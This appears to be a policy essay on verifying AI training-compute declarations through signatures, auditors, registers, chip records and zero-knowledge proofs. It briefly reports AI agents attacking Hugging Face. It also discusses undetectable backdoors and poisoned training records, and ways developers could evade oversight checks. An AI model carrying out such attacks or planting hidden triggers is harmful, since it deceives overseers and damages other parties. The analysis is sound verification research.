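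Relying on AI to sort the jobs adds another source of error. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an outside investigation of OpenAI after the company's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Sorting jobs into categories is easier than reconstructing an attack, but the hard cases in a compute log also require judging what people and agents were trying to do.

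### What a signature on the label can do

A signature could tie each label to the auditor who approved it. The auditor could add her label and a short reason to every log entry, then sign the log's Merkle root. The company would publish the signed root and the share of compute under each label, but keep the log private. If someone later questioned a job's label, the company could reveal that entry alone, and the auditor could not claim that she had labelled it differently.

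A policy-based key could test more, using the log as the secret witness. It could require that every entry has a label, that the hours use the published conversion ratios, and that the shares match the log and add up to 100%. A company then could not sign a disclosure that 20% of its compute went to capabilities if its labelled log showed 66%.

None of these rules would detect a wrong label. If the auditor relabels rlopez's job from capabilities to safety, 31,000 H100-hours move from one total to the other. The shares still match the log and add up to 100%, so either version would be signed with the key. To reject the wrong version, a rule would have to test whether the job made later models more capable. The log doesn't record that, and the training team may not yet have decided to use the results at the time of signing.

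The August proposal would be easier to turn into a signing policy. The policy could let the key sign only if a hash of each safety project's published code and results appears in a transparency log, which a computer can check. Auditors would still have to decide which parts a company may withhold.

### Officer, auditor or government

A company officer is the most obvious authorised signer, because only the company knows about all its chips and jobs. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they use compute through a channel with penalties for misreporting, beginning with the safety framework that California's frontier law requires and later moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect a chief executive who risks a penalty to order thorough internal checks. They also want the company to state explicitly that it neither used outside compute for capabilities research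 nor labelled such research as something else. An officer could still lie, or sign a false declaration in good faith because staff had hidden a project from the leadership.

An auditor's signature adds a second judgement, and financial auditing offers a model for reporting it. In the United States, auditors of listed companies describe "critical audit matters", the points that required especially difficult judgement. *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?* (Usvyatsky, 2026) discusses one that the accounting firm EY wrote about whether a data centre venture in Louisiana belonged on Meta's balance sheet. The answer depended on contracts that EY could see but investors could not. Usvyatsky nominated the passage for an award, although she noted that it left out how Meta and its partners divide decisions. An auditor of compute could tell readers more than a signature on the final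 percentages would by describing the largest jobs whose labels were in doubt and explaining her decision.

A government body could demand access that a private auditor has to negotiate. The think tank IFP wants CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to have a leading role in AI verification, and wants a fully verifiable data centre built. But if officials also decided what counts as capabilities research, they could be strict with one company and lenient with another. The AI Futures Project likes compute caps partly because they apply to every company equally, so an administration cannot use them to punish one it dislikes.

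The officer could sign a statement that the log is complete, the auditor could sign the labels, and the government could certify the auditor's key. A signing policy could require both the officer's and the auditor's signatures. Each party would then vouch for what it is best placed to know, and government officials would deal with individual labels only when investigating a complaint.

### The White House accord and the state laws

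American companies have so far promised more outside auditing than the law has required. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

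Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law, but as of December 2026 those duties are still more than a year from taking effect. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state registry for AI auditors. Recipients could use such a registry to find which auditors' keys to accept and to check whether an auditor was still in good standing. Auditors would not gain access to a company's compute log by enrolling.

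On 16 November, OpenAI signed its first agreements with outside assessors, which it presented as fulfilling the accord. The research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will study whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work during training and internal use. The announced topics do not include how the company divides its compute, but the terms show what access a company will grant voluntarily.

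### The dispute over voluntary audits

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI controls too much of the assessment process. The company often approves the members of the assessors' teams and decides which employees they may talk to. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The terms also differ between assessors, which makes their findings harder to compare.

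Zvi Mowshowitz is more positive in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the credible partners and useful investigations, which the company agreed to voluntarily, and he thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord. But he says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September.

Apollo Research's terms would matter most for an audit of labels. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may say so.

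Under the same terms, a compute auditor could have trouble labeling rlopez's job, because the log would not show its purpose. If a researcher explained the purpose over lunch, the auditor could not treat her as a source unless the company confirmed what she said. The auditor could warn readers that the company had refused to confirm something, but could not publish the correct label based only on the researcher's explanation.

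Competition is a deeper problem for voluntary schemes. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that no company wants to slow down first, because its rivals would take its customers, investors and researchers. It points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A company that cut its capabilities share to 20% would face the same pressure from a rival that stayed at 66%.

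Larsen and Dean reply that disclosures could weaken this pressure. A company may hold back partly because it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same, and audited figures would let it check. They hope this would start a "race to the top" as evidence of danger grows. They also argue that lawmakers could write a mandatory scheme faster if companies had already built and tested a voluntary one. The second argument seems stronger because it only requires companies to find out where the logs and labels fail, not to give up an advantage.

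Critics also doubt that enough capable auditors exist. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion, describes METR as having a monopoly on trust and concludes that nothing will last without legislation. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This should affect counting chip-hours less than testing a model's behaviour, but an auditor must understand current research to decide whether a new kind of experiment improves capabilities, and many of the people with that understanding work for the companies or hope to.

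A federal law could settle the terms of access, but it may not pass. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. According to the article, an AI bill could get the 60 votes needed to pass the Senate. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

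## What no signing policy can check

No signing policy can test the purpose of a research job, so auditors have to judge it. Signing policies have also failed to check how many chips a developer owns and where a model's initial weights came from. All of these failures result from what a policy takes as input.

### The indistinguishability argument

The policy checker PC in Bellare and Fuchsbauer's scheme takes only the policy *p*, the message *m* and the witness *w* as inputs, so the same inputs give the same output regardless of what happened in the data centre.

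A developer could try to sign a declaration of 3,872 chips whether it trained its model on 3,872 chips or on 16,384. If it can supply the same witness in both cases, PC((p, m), w) has the same value in both, so a key that can sign the true declaration can also sign the false one. This holds for every policy *p*, so a policy strict enough to block the false declaration would also block the true one.

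A policy can therefore check a fact only by requiring a witness that would be hard to obtain if the fact were false. The witness must also be reasonably easy to obtain if the fact is true, or honest developers could not sign. The table applies this test to the declaration of 3,872 chips.

| Witness the policy requires | How a developer with 16,384 chips could obtain it |
|---|---|
| None | It needs nothing |
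| The developer's own job log | Write a false one |
| A job log signed by an independent platform | Bribe the operator, steal the key, or do most of the training elsewhere |
| Receipts signed by the chips | Withhold the receipts of 12,512 chips, or tamper with those chips |
| An inspector's signed count of the chips | Hide chips from the inspector, or bribe her |

Only some of these obstacles are mathematical. Nobody can feasibly compute the platform's signature without its key, but whether the platform would sign a false log depends on who owns and pays it. A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness but doesn't make the witness harder to obtain.

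Adding more signatures only changes what the regulator has to trust. If the platform bases its log on readings from the chips, the regulator needs to know how hard those readings are to fake. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for finished models. No outsider can recompute a trained model and compare hashes, so users have to trust whoever attested to the training. The paper warns that an attacker who compromises the attestor or the training environment can produce valid records for a poisoned run. The evidence has to rest on a measurement or a person that the developer does not control.

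### Why "no more than" is harder to prove than "at least"

A developer that declares a total of 9.5 × 10^24 operations is claiming that training took at least that many operations and that it took no more. Evidence for the first claim is hard to fake, because the developer has to do much of the computation to produce convincing records of it. The developer can fake evidence for the second claim just by leaving some operations out of the records. The second claim is the important one for showing that training stayed below a legal threshold.

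*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the same asymmetry for states. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it may need a great deal of evidence to show that it lacks one. Inspectors therefore start from declared sites and objects, which are limited in number, and search separately for omissions. They can also use compute accounting, because the supply of computing power is finite.

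A developer can prove that something is absent from a complete record. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that adds an entry to a signed chain for every training update, including hashes of the data in that update. A verifier can then confirm whether or not a particular text was part of the recorded training. In a test on a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

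The record can show that a model was not trained on a text only if it covers all the model's training, including any done elsewhere beforehand. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has the model's full initial state. Their practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter the program.

Some facts concern data that neither the developer nor the regulator has. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* gives the example of a bank that suspects a fintech company of training a model on stolen customer records. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the company trained correctly on the dataset it committed to, but not whether that dataset overlaps with the bank's records. A policy could test for overlap only if the witness included the bank's data, and disclosing that data might break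 privacy law.

### Counting signatures

Some rules limit how often a key may sign. A regulator might want one declaration per model, or an approval that covers a single training run. Mittal and Thakkar distinguish the content of a purpose (which operations it covers) from the count (how many times the holder may perform them). A stateless check, which keeps no memory between uses, can enforce the content but not the count.

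Suppose a developer signs a declaration of 68 days in March and one of 17 days for the same model in April. The policy checker evaluates each declaration separately, so the March signature does not affect the April result. The regulator could add the rule "no earlier declaration exists", but this is another negative claim, and the developer would satisfy it by withholding the March declaration.

Privacy makes counting signers even harder. Bellare and Fuchsbauer's definition of privacy implies that a recipient cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same key. This protects employees who sign contracts. But if a regulator requires two anonymous auditors to approve a declaration, and each signature shows only that some licensed auditor made it, one auditor could sign twice and pass for two.

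Electronic cash offers a way to catch her. In the anonymous version of Mittal and Thakkar's payment token, each account has a secret number *u*. Each token also has a secret number *s* and two random numbers, *a* and *b*. When the holder uses the token, she has to answer a challenge *d*, which is different every time, with two numbers:

r₁ = u × s × d + a

r₂ = s × d + b

After one use, the random numbers hide *u*. After two uses with challenges *d* and *d′*, anyone who has both answers can subtract them, which removes *a* and *b*:

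u = (r₁ − r₁′) / (r₂ − r₂′)

For example, let u = 7, s = 3, a = 10 and b = 20. A challenge of 5 gives the answers 115 and 35, and a challenge of 9 gives 199 and 47. The differences are 84 and 12, and 84/12 = 7, which is u. The real scheme does this arithmetic modulo a large prime.

An authority could give each auditor one such token per declaration, so that signing twice would reveal her account. But somebody would have to keep the first answer and compare it with the second. If signers use their own names, as most would on compute declarations, a list of earlier signatures is enough to detect a second signing, and the tokens are unnecessary.

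### Adding up separate declarations

A stateless policy also cannot add up declarations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, improves it with another 3 × 10^25, and then uses a further 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. California's law counts later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so the finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. If the developer declares each run separately and the policy checks each total on its own, all three fall below the threshold.

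A lower limit per declaration would not solve this. With a limit of 3.3 × 10^25, three declarations could not total more than 10^26, but the key could not sign an honest report of the first run. The developer could also split the work into more than three runs.

A better policy requires the parent run's signed declaration as a witness. The parent run is the one that produced the weights from which the new run starts. The policy then tests whether:

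declared total = parent's declared total + compute of this run

The second declaration would have to state 9 × 10^25 and the third 1.2 × 10^26. If the developer named the right parent, it could no longer sign a statement that the finished model is below the threshold. The table shows what happens to the third declaration if it names a different parent.

| Parent named for the third run | Total the policy requires | Below 10^26? |
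|---|---|---|
| Second run | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |
| First run | 9 × 10^25 | Yes |
| None | 3 × 10^25 | Yes |

The policy adds correctly in every row. But it cannot detect a missing parent, because a developer that started from new weights would submit the same text and evidence as one that left the parent out.

Hashes are of some help in checking a model's starting weights. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists six kinds of training claim that a developer can sign and tie to the hash of the finished model, including the datasets, the code, and the start and end times. The list has no separate entry for the starting weights, so a regulator would have to add one before it could search a register of finished models for their hash. A developer could defeat the search by changing a single weight very slightly, which would produce an unrelated hash and leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

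Requiring evidence of origin for every run would be safer. The developer would have to supply either a parent's declaration whose final weights match the new run's starting weights, or proof that the starting weights were random, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not yet consider ready. Trained weights would fail the second test, so the developer could no longer hide a parent by omitting it. A platform or another independent recorder would still have to confirm which weights the chips had loaded.

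Merging models can also cause compute to be counted twice. Suppose the developer trains two versions of the 6 × 10^25 model, using another 3 × 10^25 on each, and then averages their weights. Each version has a declared total of 9 × 10^25, and adding the two gives 1.8 × 10^26. The correct total is 1.2 × 10^26, because both versions share the first run. Each declaration would need to list every earlier run and its compute, as flexHEG's guarantee processors do for chips, so that a shared run counts only once.

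### How a model behaves

Regulators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, so they might prefer a signed statement about its behaviour. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups existing zero-knowledge systems by what they certify. Some prove that a committed model produced a given output, and others prove that the developer carried out each training step correctly. A third group proves a property of the training or its result, such as a committed model's score on test inputs. The computation needed to prove a score does not depend on how long training took.

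*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a system for proving a model's test scores. The auditor specifies what the test will measure, the developer commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. Making a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations that the system covers. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

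Such a proof passes the test from the indistinguishability argument, because a model that scores badly on the auditor's texts cannot produce it. A policy-based key could require it as the witness for the statement "this model scored at least 90% on these texts". The statement "this model is safe" is different, because it covers texts that nobody tested. If a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million, the chance that 10,000 random prompts all miss the problem is:

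(1 − 10^−6)^10,000 ≈ 99%

Random testing is even less useful if the developer or an intruder has trained the model to misbehave only when given a secret phrase. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide such a trigger in a classifier so that no efficient tester can find it by querying the model. A signing policy based on such tests therefore could not distinguish a clean classifier from one with the backdoor.

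Evidence about training does not rule out a backdoor, because an honest record can describe training on a dataset in which someone planted the trigger. Conversely, according to *OVIG* (2026), checking the finished model's behaviour does not establish that a provider of outsourced training followed the declared process. A regulator that cares about both the process and the behaviour needs separate evidence for each.

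Someone also has to decide what to test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes hardware attestation for a model that helps assess grant applications. The attestation can show that the approved model applied the approved criteria, but not that the criteria are sound. Scher and Thiergart see a similar limit for treaties. Secure enclaves could let one country confirm that it is testing the model another country deploys, but Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluation may still be too immature to verify many important properties.

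### Promises about the future

Developers also make promises, such as "we will not use this model internally before 1 March" or "we will not train it further". At signing, a developer that will keep its promise can submit the same text and evidence as one that will break it. Better instruments would not help, because the promise has not yet been kept or broken. The developer itself may not know what it will do, since a new chief executive or a rival's release could change its plans.

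Cryptography can limit access to data, but it cannot take back readable data that someone already holds, and it offers little control over how they use it. Mittal and Thakkar call this the release problem. One of their examples is a dataset licensed for training one model. They present no scheme that enforces the licence, because a company that can read the data can train a second model on it. Similarly, a developer that holds its own model's weights can copy them and run or retrain the copy on any suitable chips.

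A regulator can replace some promises with checks made during the conduct. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, for example, the auditor tests the compute ceiling during the run. The equivalent for a promise about use is attested inference, in which an enclave signs a statement about which model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, found only partial support for attested inference among the vendors it examined. Google Cloud sells confidential computing but doesn't offer it through the interface customers use to query its Gemini models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service.

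Attested answers also give no information about copies of the model running elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre with strong security and watching that building closely. Guards and instruments could then check a promise such as "we will not use this model before 1 March" day by day, by monitoring what leaves the building.

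A financial deposit could make promises more credible. A policy could require proof that the developer had placed €500 million in escrow, to be forfeited if it broke its promise. Any developer with enough money could obtain that proof, so it would not show whether the developer intended to keep the promise. A developer that broke its promise would lose the deposit only if someone detected the breach, so the deposit would be more expensive only for a developer that expected to be caught.

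### The six cases compared

| Case | Who signs | What the scheme enforces | Whom one must trust | What stays open | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys limited by a policy | The developer, with a key from an authority | The declaration satisfies the policy | The authority and whoever produced the witness | False statements that the policy permits | Evidence from a source the developer does not control |
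| Limits on who signs | Auditors, or several parties jointly | The signer has the right attributes, or enough parties signed | The authority that records the attributes, and the signers | Whether signers are independent, free and well informed | Checks on conflicts of interest, and access to original records |
| Platform records | The training platform | The files and settings match the job it ran | The platform's operator | Earlier training elsewhere, and mislabelled data | Signed records of parent runs, and inspection of data |
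| Chip records | The chips or their guarantee processors | Receipts match the work of registered chips | The manufacturers, and whoever approves the firmware | Unregistered chips, and compute behind imported data | Tracking chips from the factory, and inspections |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The auditor signs the frozen record, and the developer proves samples of it | Sampled steps follow the committed specification | Whoever builds and installs the network taps | Work outside the taps, and the origin of the initial weights | A count of all chips, and evidence of where the weights came from |
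| Audited disclosures | A company officer and an auditor | The auditor has reviewed the log and its labels | The auditor and the company's logging software | Wrong labels and hidden compute | Independent logging, interviews and whistleblowers |

All six cases also leave untested behaviour and future conduct open, so the table omits them.

Combining two cases helps when one supplies what the other lacks. A platform or a set of chips can produce the witness that a policy-based key needs. An audited disclosure needs a log that the company did not write, and chip receipts could supply the hours but not the labels. Combining cases helps less when both have the same gap. A platform record and a zero-knowledge proof can both start from weights that the developer trained elsewhere, so adding one to the other gives a regulator little more assurance about where the weights came from.

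For a domestic regulator whose companies mostly cooperate, platform records and a shared register look like the best value. Vandendriessche and colleagues have already built a small version of such a platform, whereas guarantee processors and proofs of frontier training need years of development. Rival states would have reason to wait for those methods, because neither would trust a platform in the other's territory.

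### Which gaps can be closed

Shared state, a record that all recipients of declarations can consult, is the simplest remedy. It lets them count declarations and compare contradictory versions. It also lets a regulator add up the compute of separate runs, if the developer names each run's parents. A regulator could keep a register and reject any declaration that isn't in it, but the register has to cover everyone who relies on the declarations. If California and New York kept separate registers, a developer could file the first run in one state and the later two in the other, and neither state would see the full 1.2 × 10^26. A transparency log that both states read would solve this.

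Independent measurement can reveal undeclared chips, understated operations and invented training records. The UN's brief describes compute as suitable for verification because inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting those connections. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, which could carry text but not the gradients that chips exchange in large training runs.

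A rough calculation shows why this could work. At two bytes each, the gradients of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes. Sending them once over a link limited to one megabyte per second would take more than nine days, while the same link could carry about 250,000 tokens of text every second. Inspectors could check the cables instead of relying on the developer's claim that it isn't using the chips for a large training run. But developers are learning to train with less communication, so the limit might need to become stricter over time.

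People have to judge the purpose of a research job, whether an auditor is independent and which tests to run. A signature can record who made a judgement but cannot show that it was right. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for a wide range of claims, including those about how a company develops its models. An engineer can explain her team's reasons for running an experiment, and no meter can record those reasons. She can also lie or misremember, so an auditor would want to question several people separately.

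Two of the gaps remain open because no known method can show in general that a large model has no hidden trigger, or verify a promise before the time comes to keep it. Scher and Thiergart mention that AI systems trusted by both sides might one day check complex properties without revealing secrets, but this depends on favourable advances in AI. A regulator can still reduce the harm from both gaps by restricting where a model may run and watching how people use it.

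### Whether the argument proves too much

The indistinguishability argument applies equally to a company's accounts. A firm with real sales and a firm with invented ones can file the same balance sheet, supported by invoices they printed themselves. Arms-control declarations have the same weakness. Company accounts and arms-control declarations are still useful, so a critic could say the argument sets a standard no declaration has ever met.

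The critic is right that a declaration can be useful even if nobody can verify it from the document alone. But accounts and arms-control declarations are useful largely because people compare them with other evidence. Financial auditors write to banks and count stock. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors track materials, visit sites and, since 1997, take environmental samples. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, states report their own figures while scientists measure the atmosphere independently.

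The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime. Harack and colleagues explain that states accepted this partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. States considered chemical weapons more useful in war and did not agree to ban them until they had worked out how to verify a ban, which took decades. If governments come to see advanced AI as a serious military advantage, they will probably want more than signed statements.

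Even weak outside checks can make a signed declaration useful. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion and a one-in-five chance of being caught if it gives the European Commission a false figure. The maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be €600 million, and a signature makes it easier to impose. The expected cost of lying could therefore reach €120 million. The fine would not deter a company that expected to gain more than that from the lie, or one that thought nobody would check the figure.

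A sale in a company's accounts is easier to check because the buyer usually keeps a record too, whereas a training run in the developer's own data centre has no counterparty. Chip suppliers and power companies have related records, but these don't show which model the chips were training. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably verify compliance with rules on AI development from outside a country and will need that country's cooperation.

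That cooperation puts secrets at risk. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security services worked, and thorough checks on biological weapons could expose the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies. Harack and colleagues note that an inspection that revealed only whether a country complied might avoid this conflict altogether. Cryptography can help inspections approach that ideal. An inspector could sign her count of a developer's chips, and the developer could use the signed count as a secret input to a proof that its declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' capacity. A treaty partner would learn that the figures agree without learning how many chips the developer owns.
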